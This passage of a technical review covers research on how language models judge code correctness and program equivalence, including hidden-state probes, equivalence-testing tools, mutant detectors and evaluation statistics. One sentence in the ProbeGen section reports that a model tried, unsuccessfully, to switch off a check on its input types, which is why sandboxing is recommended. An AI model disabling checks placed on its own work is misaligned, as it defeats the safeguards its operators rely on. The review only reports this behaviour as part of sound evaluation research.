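The probe could have relied on prompt length, which alone gave an AUC of 0.657. Di Cicco removed the part of each number that length could predict, and the probe still reached an AUC of 0.842. Length explains little of the result, but this control doesn't remove other signs of difficulty. A probe that reads finished programs could also score well by recognising hard problems.

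Outside code, hidden states often add little to the information available from the question or the model's output. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe of hidden states with baselines that included each question's difficulty category, and the hidden states raised accuracy by at most about three percentage points. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to information from the output raised the AUC by 0.002 to 0.060.

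Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, probed two open models as they repaired real software projects. The probes predicted whether the current version of the code passed its tests with an AUC of up to 0.83. With randomly shuffled labels the AUC fell to 0.50, so the probes weren't just memorising examples. Similar probes also predicted, better than chance, the results of the agent's edits up to about 25 steps later. Silva and colleagues take this as a sign that the models anticipate their future programs, but the probes could partly be detecting which tasks the agent is likely to solve. The agents also ran tests as they worked, so some of the signal may come from test results they had already read.

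### A feature for incorrect code

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's small model Gemma-2-2B for features that predict whether its solutions to MBPP exercises will fail. The best one had an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged programs that are incorrect, with recall $R$, the share of incorrect programs that the feature flags:

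$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The feature had a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985. But Gemma failed about 70.1% of the exercises, so flagging every program as incorrect would give a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824. The feature must have flagged nearly all the correct programs too. Its AUC was only about 0.6.

The best feature for predicting correct code had an F1 of 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that models represent errors better than correctness. Base rates explain most of the difference in F1, since labelling everything correct would give only 0.46, and the features for predicting correct and incorrect code had similar AUCs. Like Di Cicco's probe, these features come from the end of the prompt, so they can't reflect a fault in code the model has read.

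Steering with another feature fixed 4.04% of the incorrect solutions but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. In 1,000 exercises, that would mean about 28 repairs and 44 new failures. Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the detector predicts an error, but a detector that flags nearly everything would trigger steering almost every time.

Removing the steering feature's direction from the model's weights broke 83.6% of the correct solutions, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature. The model then often wrote only comments or nothing. The direction seems necessary for writing code in general, so this result is weaker evidence that it represents correctness. The model did not judge programs in any of these experiments.

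In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish finished Java functions with bugs from their corrected versions, using features from two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. The best F1 was 0.89 on a set of 90 recent bugs from GitHub, 0.76 on a larger set of real bugs, and 0.67 on artificially inserted ones. Half the functions in each set were buggy, so labelling every function buggy would also score 0.67. The result on artificial bugs is therefore no evidence of detection, and the 0.89 comes from a test set of only about 36 functions. Melo and colleagues warn that their features may reflect superficial patterns, because other researchers have found similarly interpretable features in untrained networks with random weights.

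### Telling a solution from its mutant

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested whether an internal signal of correctness remains reliable when the programs change. They studied the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeLlama-7B and OpenCoder-8B. Their best method for building the signal was to subtract the average hidden state of incorrect programs from that of correct ones. A program scores higher the further its hidden state points along the resulting direction.

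Earlier studies paired a benchmark's own solution with a model's failed attempt at the same task, so the two programs differed in style and algorithm as well as in correctness. To isolate the fault, Ribeiro and colleagues applied 20 kinds of small edit to the benchmark solutions, such as replacing an operator or deleting a statement, and kept the edited programs, or mutants, that failed a test. This gave 27,928 mutants for BigCodeBench, whose tasks use Python libraries, and 4,566 for HumanEval.

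They then had a larger Qwen model rewrite the mutants without changing their behaviour, and kept 10,847 rewrites that failed in the same way as the original mutants. If the signal depended on details such as variable names, adding these rewrites should have changed the results.

The table gives averages over the four models. In the first test, each solution was paired with one mutant, and the signal had to score the solution higher. In the second, it had to pick the correct program from four candidates for the same task, where the incorrect ones were independent attempts. Guessing would score 50% on the first test and 25% on the second.

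| Programs used to build the signal | BigCodeBench, mutants | BigCodeBench, four candidates | HumanEval, mutants | HumanEval, four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions and failed attempts | not tested | 56.7% | not tested | 52.8% |
| Solutions and mutants | 83.3% | 19.6% | 71.6% | 47.6% |
| The same, with rewritten mutants added | 81.7% | 19.0% | 71.1% | 48.5% |

On BigCodeBench, the signal that separated solutions from mutants was useless for judging independent attempts. Reading the signal from the wrong layer caused part of the failure, but even the best layer, chosen after the results were known, reached only 36.8%. On HumanEval, the signal transferred to independent attempts much better.

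The rewrites hardly changed any score, so the signal doesn't seem to depend on names or layout, but this doesn't show that it tracks behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues rewrote only the broken programs, so the correct program in every pair was still the benchmark's original solution. A signal that only distinguished original code from altered code would pass the same test. Some edits also leave odd-looking code, such as `if True:`, and the signal might reflect that oddness rather than the code's effect. This would explain why the signal failed on BigCodeBench's independent attempts, which were written as ordinary solutions. Rewriting the correct programs as well would test this explanation.

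A probe's failure at one token position is also weak evidence that the information is missing from the hidden states. On BigCodeBench, one version of the signal scored between 71% and 77% when the team averaged the hidden states over the whole program, but only 48% to 54% with the last token. On HumanEval, using the last token worked better than averaging.

Mistral-7B, one of the four models, was among the most extreme over-accepters in Oza and colleagues' tests, accepting nearly every copy, sound or broken. Yet its hidden states separated solutions from mutants in 81.2% of the BigCodeBench pairs and 63.0% of the HumanEval pairs. This suggests that its hidden states reflect some alterations that don't affect its verdict. The evidence is indirect, because the two studies used different programs, edits and prompts, and Ribeiro and colleagues never asked for a verdict. Ranking two programs for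 the same task is also easier than judging each one separately.

### Information the model itself can use

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, tested directly whether a model can use the information that a probe finds. They asked models for the output of short programs that return a single digit. This invented program is of the same kind:

```python
def run():
    x, y = 2, 6
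    x, y = y + 1, x
    x, y = y + 1, x
    x, y = y + 1, x
    return x
```

The answer is 8. The team used a probe at each layer to try to read the answer from the hidden state. They also copied that state into a second prompt, which contained the question but not the code, and ran the model's remaining layers to finish the calculation. If those layers produced the right digit, the model could use the state without processing the program again.

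In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe could read the answer an average of 10.7 layers, or about 38% of the model's depth, before the model could use it. In some runs, the probe found the right answer but the model never reached a usable form of it. When Chen and colleagues reinserted the early state near the end of these runs, the model gave the correct answer in 22% to 38% of cases, depending on the type of program. Those runs therefore contained useful information that the normal computation had not used.

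In other runs, the model reached a usable answer and then lost it in later layers. Restoring the earlier state corrected 47.8% of these runs. When the same calculation was written as a loop, the probe could read the answer at about the same depth, but the model more often got the answer into a form it could use.

The size of the gap depends partly on how the team measured it. They counted from the first layer where the probe was right, so a lucky guess could set the starting point too early, although their main results held when they required two or three correct layers in a row. The larger limitation is that information about one output may not be enough to judge equivalence, which requires comparing what two programs do, often on an unspecified input.

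### Hidden states at the moment of the verdict

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, come closest to probing over-acceptance itself. They asked Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-OSS-20B whether programs the models had written met their descriptions, and required a single-token answer of "Yes" or "No". They read the hidden state at the position where the model answered.

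The table compares a probe with the probability the model assigned to "Yes". The acceptance rates follow from the paper's pass rates, overall acceptance rates and balanced accuracies. LiveCodeBench contains contest problems.

| Model and benchmark | Sound accepted | Broken accepted | AUC, probability of "Yes" | AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 80% | 31% | 0.815 | 0.844 |
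| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 82% | 65% | 0.648 | 0.688 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, LiveCodeBench | 50% | 24% | 0.723 | 0.793 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, BigCodeBench | 55% | 32% | 0.646 | 0.649 |

Qwen3-Coder clearly over-accepts on BigCodeBench, but the probe did only slightly better than the model's own probabilities. It should have done much better if the hidden states contained a clear but unused sign of the faults. Under the equal-spread assumption of signal detection theory, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 61% using the probability of "Yes" and 64% using the probe, compared with 58% for the model's actual verdicts.

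The probe had a larger advantage when Campos and colleagues trained and tested it on the same programming language. For Qwen3-Coder, it reached an AUC of 0.878, against 0.759 for the probability of "Yes". When they tested it on a different language, the AUCs were 0.790 and 0.755, and for GPT-OSS-20B the advantage almost disappeared (0.693 against 0.691). Much of the remaining advantage came from recognising hard problems. Among programs for the same problem, no method exceeded an AUC of 0.64 in a new language, and for Qwen3-Coder none beat its probability of "Yes".

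One probe that seems to detect GPT-OSS-20B's hidden knowledge of its own mistakes may have learned little more than whether the model answered "Yes" or "No". On LiveCodeBench, the probe predicted whether the model's verdict was right with an AUC of 0.829, while the model's confidence in that verdict gave only 0.569. But about 89% of the model's acceptances there were right, compared with 27% of its rejections, so trusting every "Yes" and distrusting every "No" would give an AUC of about 0.81. Reliance on the answer would also explain why the probe's AUC fell to 0.478 on BigCodeBench, where the pattern of right and wrong verdicts is different.

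To find the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict, Campos and colleagues also copied a small part of the state from one judgement into another. In some later layers of GPT-OSS-20B, this produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but the same part predicted whether a verdict was right no better than randomly chosen parts did. In Qwen3-Coder, the part that controlled the verdict did help predict whether it was right. So finding what controls a verdict doesn't necessarily show whether the model has information about the fault.

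These results make it less likely that a model holds a lot of information it doesn't use, at least for immediate verdicts. They don't rule it out, because Campos and colleagues used linear methods and applied the verdict probes at a single position. GPT-OSS-20B also had to answer without its usual reasoning.

### An experiment on equivalence judgements

A search in December 2026 found no study that probed a model while it judged whether two programs were equivalent. A direct test could run an open model that accepts many broken near-copies, such as Mistral-7B, on sound and broken versions of several hundred functions. Each function would have both near-copies and rewrites, as in the crossed design described earlier.

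Researchers would ask the model whether each version of a function is equivalent to the original, and record its hidden states at the changed code and at the answer. They would train a probe to distinguish sound versions from broken ones on some functions and test it on others, using only functions where the model had accepted one version of each kind. Since the model would have accepted every version, the probe couldn't succeed by relying on the model's verdict. Recognising hard functions wouldn't help either, because each function would appear once as sound and once as broken. The probe would also have to distinguish the versions better than the model's own probability of "equivalent" does.

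If the probe failed at every layer and at both positions, the fault would probably be absent, or present only in a form that a linear probe can't read. If it succeeded, researchers could reinsert the informative state in a later layer, as Chen and colleagues did, and see whether the verdict changed:

- If the model then rejected the broken versions but still accepted their sound twins, it had usable information that its normal computation didn't use.
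- If it rejected both, the intervention only made the model stricter.
- If neither verdict changed, the probe could read something that the model couldn't use, at least in that form.

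## Lowering the rate of false acceptance in practice

A verdict of "equivalent" is useful only if programs that receive it are less likely to be faulty than the full set the model judged. Suppose a team has 1,000 code changes, 200 of them broken, and a model accepts or rejects each one. The counts in the table are calculated from rates that Sun and colleagues measured on pairs of a C++ program and a Java or Python program, and are not results of the study.

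| Model | Sound changes accepted (of 800) | Broken changes accepted (of 200) | Broken share of accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o4-mini | 664 | 20 | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 588 | 120 | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 796 | 195 | 19.7% |

GPT-o4-mini accepts 83.0% of the 800 sound changes, or 664, and 9.8% of the 200 broken ones, or 19.6. Broken changes therefore make up 2.9% of the 683.6 it accepts, compared with 20% of all the changes, so its acceptance is real evidence that a change is sound. Acceptance by Llama-3.1-8B provides almost no evidence of this.

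A model's acceptance multiplies the odds that a change is broken by $F/H$, where $F$ is the false acceptance rate and $H$ is the acceptance rate for sound programs. This ratio is 0.12 for GPT-o4-mini, 0.82 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B. If 2% of the changes were broken, about 0.2% of those GPT-o4-mini accepted would be broken, compared with about 2% of those Llama-3.1-8B accepted.

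These changes come from contest programs, so the rates may differ for real changes. GPT-o4-mini would also reject 136 correct changes, 43% of all its rejections, and somebody would have to check them.

### Finding an input that separates the programs

The strongest evidence against a change is an input on which the old and new programs give different outputs. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) introduces ProbeGen, a system that searches for such inputs. A model reads both programs and writes code that generates inputs. ProbeGen then runs both programs on these inputs and shows the model the outputs. If the two programs' outputs match on every input, the model uses them to try again.

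The model only has to generate an input that exposes the fault. It doesn't have to predict any output, so mistakes in tracing can't affect the comparison.

ProbeGen samples three sets of inputs in parallel, follows each with two more, and then continues all six branches for two further rounds. This takes at most 21 model calls per pair (3 + 6 + 6 + 6). In a separate test of search strategies, extra rounds of feedback helped more than extra independent attempts.

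Allamanis and Yin tested ProbeGen on about 10,000 model-written solutions to Python problems, comparing each with a reference solution. ProbeGen found differences in 43% of the solutions that had passed the benchmark's unit tests. Many differences don't matter, so a second model call discarded those it classified as irrelevant, which left 24.3% of passing solutions with a significant difference. Two people checked a sample of the remaining differences and judged 77.1% of them valid, which lowers the estimate to 18.7% of passing solutions.

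The filter has to decide which inputs are valid, which can be hard even for people. One task asked for the number of times a string occurs in a text, ignoring case. Two solutions gave different results on Greek text because capital sigma has two lower-case forms, and one solution converted the whole string at once while the other converted it letter by letter. The difference might not matter in a student exercise, but it could be a bug in software for Greek users.

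If the search finds no difference, the programs may still differ. ProbeGen found no difference in 10.6% of the solutions that the unit tests had shown to be wrong (5.9 of every 55.6). Allamanis and Yin had asked the models for varied solutions, sometimes telling them to act as a "tired" or "careless" programmer, which may have made many of the bugs easy to find. ProbeGen also couldn't run about 11% of the solutions.

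Random testing needs no model calls, but it works poorly when nobody has defined the valid inputs. In the same study, a random tester that knew only the input types reported a difference in about 72% of the solutions that had passed their unit tests. Many of those differences came from inputs that the tasks didn't allow. The code also needs a sandbox, because in one run the model tried and failed to switch off the check on its input types.

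### Pull requests that are meant to change behaviour

In a real project, changed code may be difficult to reach from outside the program. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) traces which public functions call the changed code and gives a model instructions for reaching it. It then runs the tests that the model writes and reports which changed lines they missed so that the model can try again. It exposed a difference in behaviour in 78.2% of 463 pull requests (proposed changes to a project).

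Most pull requests are supposed to change something, so a difference in behaviour isn't enough to reject one. In *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a model therefore lists which behaviour should change and which should stay the same before it writes any tests. In one example, a change to a video downloader was meant to handle broken links. The model also listed that working links should still work, and a test of this exposed a bug the change had introduced.

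Their system, ORION, reached an F1 score of 0.61 on 154 pull requests, half of which had introduced a bug. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code scored 0.52. But flagging every pull request would score 0.67 on this balanced set, so F1 alone doesn't show that ORION is a good judge. If its unrounded score of 0.6125 comes from one verdict on each pull request, the only counts that fit are 49 of 77 bugs caught and 34 of 77 clean requests flagged. ORION would then have a false acceptance rate of 36% and a $d'$ of about 0.5, which is low.

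ORION was more convincing in actual use. Among 1,459 recently merged pull requests, it found nine reproducible bug candidates, and the projects' maintainers confirmed eight. At about 15 minutes per pull request, each confirmed bug took roughly 46 hours of running time.

### Predicting each program's behaviour separately

Sometimes nobody can run the code, for instance because it depends on a system that no longer exists. Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, designed FEAGENT for such cases. A model that sees both programs may assume that they agree and explain both accordingly, so FEAGENT asks for separate predictions:

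1. Ordinary analysis tools turn each program into a graph of its calls, branches and data flow, and match the corresponding parts.
2. From these parts, FEAGENT draws up questions to settle. For `count_above`, one would be whether both versions treat a value equal to the limit in the same way.
3. A model proposes inputs that could settle the open questions, such as the list [2, 5, 9] with the limit 5.
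4. Two separate model runs each receive one program and the input, and predict what it does, including errors and side effects. Neither run sees the other program or the other prediction. Here one should predict 1 and the other 2.
5. Fixed rules, which no model can overrule, compare the predictions. A stable difference on a valid input gives "inequivalent". "Equivalent" requires an answer to every mandatory question, no contradiction and enough confidence. Everything else is "unclear".

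Separate predictions don't prevent every shared mistake, because a model may still trace a broken program as though it were the correct one.

Kachroo and colleagues ran FEAGENT, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model, on three sets of Python pairs from EquiBench. Its verdict differed from the published label on 230 of 1,200 pairs. In 216 of these cases, the programs were labelled equivalent but behaved differently when run. They also tested FEAGENT on 331 patches to real projects, each of which had passed all its tests. It flagged 109 as different from the official fix, and running the code confirmed the difference in 94, though a patch can differ from the official fix without being wrong.

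Kachroo and colleagues say that false "equivalent" verdicts matter more than overall accuracy, but they don't report how often these occur. All 216 confirmed disagreements between FEAGENT and the labels involved pairs labelled equivalent. That leaves 14 disagreements, so FEAGENT accepted at most 14 of the 600 pairs labelled inequivalent, or 2.3%. The rate on all broken pairs could be higher, because nobody ran the pairs on which FEAGENT agreed with the label. Kachroo and colleagues also didn't test FEAGENT without the graphs or the separate predictions, so it isn't clear which parts help, and Opus 4.6 with a simple prompt might do nearly as well.

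The faulty labels also affect earlier results. In EquiBench's set of independently written contest programs, 111 of the 200 pairs labelled equivalent turned out to differ. GPT-o4-mini's answers matched the old labels on 82% of the 400 pairs in this set, so it made at most about 74 errors by those labels. Each faulty pair it rejected counted as an error, so it must have accepted at least 37 of the 111, a third, and the benchmark counted those false acceptances as correct. This assumes that the contest problems allow the inputs that exposed the differences, as Kachroo and colleagues' procedure requires.

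### Training a detector

Developers who use mutation testing need to remove equivalent mutants, because no test can detect them. Tian, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection*, compared several ways of finding them in Java, and Shu and colleagues extended the comparison to C and newer models. The next table gives the Java results, with precision and recall averaged over the two classes, equivalent and broken. The last two columns are reconstructed from those scores and the class sizes.

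| Method | Precision | Recall | Equivalent accepted (of 249) | Broken accepted (of 1,401) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler comparison (Soot) | 51.3% | 51.8% | 68 | 332 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, prompted | 60.2% | 61.0% | 88 | 187 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fine-tuned | 82.4% | 70.5% | 109 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, prompted | 59.2% | 59.7% | 81 | 184 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned | 92.8% | 77.0% | 136 | 10 |
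| UniXcoder, fine-tuned | 94.3% | 81.8% | 160 | 9 |

Fine-tuning made the models much better judges. Qwen's $d'$ rose from about 0.7 to 1.8 and GPT-3.5's from 0.7 to 2.6. UniXcoder did best, although it has only about 110 million parameters. It took about 43 minutes to train and takes 0.04 seconds per pair.

The compiler check compiles and optimises both programs and accepts them only if the resulting code is identical, so it should almost never accept a broken program. It looks far worse than it should because Shu and colleagues count a pair that doesn't compile as an error, which means a broken mutant that doesn't compile counts as accepted. Tian and colleagues found 363 pairs that failed to compile because configuration files were missing, which probably accounts for most of the 332 false acceptances. A team could treat a failed compilation as "unclear" and use this check first, since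 a match is strong evidence of equivalence.

The results for C show that a score can improve even when the model does not. The table gives Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's results on 453 equivalent and 91 broken mutants, with counts reconstructed in the same way.

| Training | Equivalent accepted | Broken accepted | F1 | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, prompted | 74 | 4 | 29.6% | 0.7 | +1.3 |
| C mutants | 432 | 75 | 57.5% | 0.8 | −1.3 |
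| C and Java mutants | 421 | 43 | 74.0% | 1.5 | −0.7 |

Training on C mutants nearly doubled the model's F1 score but hardly improved its ability to tell equivalent mutants from broken ones. Before training, it rejected almost every mutant. Afterwards it accepted almost all of them, including 82% of the broken ones. About 83% of the C training pairs were equivalent, so the model may have learned to give the more common answer. It became clearly better at judging mutants only when the training set also included the Java mutants. Another detector, based on CodeBERT without fine-tuning, accepted every C mutant and still had an F1 score of 45.4%, more than twice that of GPT-4 with a prompt (19.4%).

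A trained detector is fast, but it doesn't produce an input that a developer could check. Shu and colleagues also split the mutants at random, so mutants of the same program could appear in both the training and test sets. A detector will probably do worse on a new project. Oza and colleagues' fine-tuned models improved greatly on artificial edits but little on human mistakes, which supports this concern.

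### Combining models

Sun and colleagues suggest combining models with opposite leans, but they don't test it. The simplest way is to accept a program only if both models accept it. If their errors were independent, the acceptance rates would multiply:

$$H = H_1 H_2, \qquad F = F_1 F_2$$

For GPT-o4-mini and GPT-OSS-20B on the C++ pairs, this would reduce false acceptance from about 10% for either model to 1%, but it would also reduce acceptance of sound programs to 53%.

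For a pair of models to work well together, both need to be able to tell broken programs from sound ones, and they need to make different mistakes. Pairing a model that tends to accept programs with one that tends to reject them isn't enough. Llama-3.1-8B accepts nearly everything and CodeLlama-13B rejects most things, but together they would accept 35% of the sound programs and 28% of the broken ones, almost the same as CodeLlama-13B alone.

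Strong models seem to share many mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash shared 24 of GPT-o4-mini's 81 persistent errors, and faulty labels can explain at most 17 of those 24. If each model erred independently on 10% of pairs, we'd expect about one shared error. Taking a vote over several runs of the same model is even less likely to help than a vote across models, because it can't correct an error the model makes every time.

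A search in December 2026 found no test of combined models on equivalence judgements. The closest study is *Beyond Consensus*, in which 14 models judged feedback on students' programs. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that at least four models judged invalid caught 30.9% and kept 95.5% of the valid feedback. The researchers needed labelled examples to find that four was the best threshold.

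Voting could help only a little because most of the 14 models leaned heavily towards acceptance. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback and accepted 83.8% of the valid feedback, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.1. The four-vote rule scored only slightly higher, at 1.2, despite using all 14 models.

The same study describes a correction that works for batches of code. If a model's $H$ and $F$ are known and it accepts a share $A$ of a batch, the share of broken programs is

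$$b = \frac{H-A}{H-F}$$

The researchers fitted a fuller version of this relation to all 14 models at once, and it estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points. The correction can't identify which programs are broken, and it needs a model that distinguishes well between correct and broken programs. An error of one point in $A$ would change the estimate by about 56 points with Llama-3.1-8B's rates and by 1.4 points with GPT-o4-mini's.

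### Telling a model to be stricter

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt, for example by adding "accept only if you are certain". This may lower false acceptance without making the model better at telling sound programs from broken ones. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's $d'$ on the C++ pairs is about 0.4. If a stricter prompt only moved the model's threshold, and reduced false acceptance from 60% to GPT-o4-mini's 9.8%, the model would accept 18% of the sound programs. In the example of 1,000 changes, it would accept 143 sound and 20 broken ones. About 12% of the accepted changes would be broken, four times the share with GPT-o4-mini.

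*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* found that prompts asking for explanations and fixes had much the same effect on GPT-4o. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found a related problem when models chose between two answers to a coding task. Small cues in the prompt, such as an appeal to authority, raised accuracy when they favoured the right answer and sharply lowered it when they favoured the wrong one. Similarly, a prompt that favours rejection could seem excellent when tested mostly on broken programs, because rejection is usually the right answer there.

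A stricter threshold can still be worthwhile when missed bugs are expensive. Moving GPT-o4-mini's threshold just enough to halve its false acceptance rate would make it accept about 10 fewer broken changes per 1,000 and reject about 86 more sound ones. A bank might make that trade for its payment code, but a team building a prototype probably wouldn't.

Asking for reasoning before the verdict, as described earlier, made some models better judges but only shifted the threshold of others.

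### Checking whether a remedy works

A team can find out which of these has happened by running the old and new methods on the same set of correct and broken programs. None of these programs should have been used to write the prompt, train the detector or choose a voting rule. They should resemble the team's own code and include faults that its tests have missed.

The first step is to calculate $H$, $F$, $d'$ and $c$ for both methods. If $F$ falls and $d'$ stays the same, the method has only become stricter. "Unclear" should count as not accepted, because somebody still has to check the program and because a method that answered "unclear" to every hard pair would otherwise look perfect.

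Small tests can't detect small improvements. With 200 correct and 200 broken programs and rates like GPT-o4-mini's, $d'$ has a margin of error of about 0.3, so a rise from 2.2 to 2.4 could easily be chance.

If the method gives a graded score, the team can compare AUCs instead. *Functional Entropy* (2026) does this for models that judge equivalence as part of a system for predicting whether code is correct. In one setting, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the judge lowered the AUC by 0.023.

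Checking which verdicts changed also helps. Suppose GPT-o4-mini accepts 166 of the 200 sound programs and 20 of the 200 broken ones, and a new prompt turns 40 of these acceptances into rejections. If those 40 were a random sample of the acceptances, about four of the programs would be broken. If the prompt only raised the threshold for acceptance, about 12 would be. The prompt has made the model a better judge only if clearly more than 12 of the 40 are broken.
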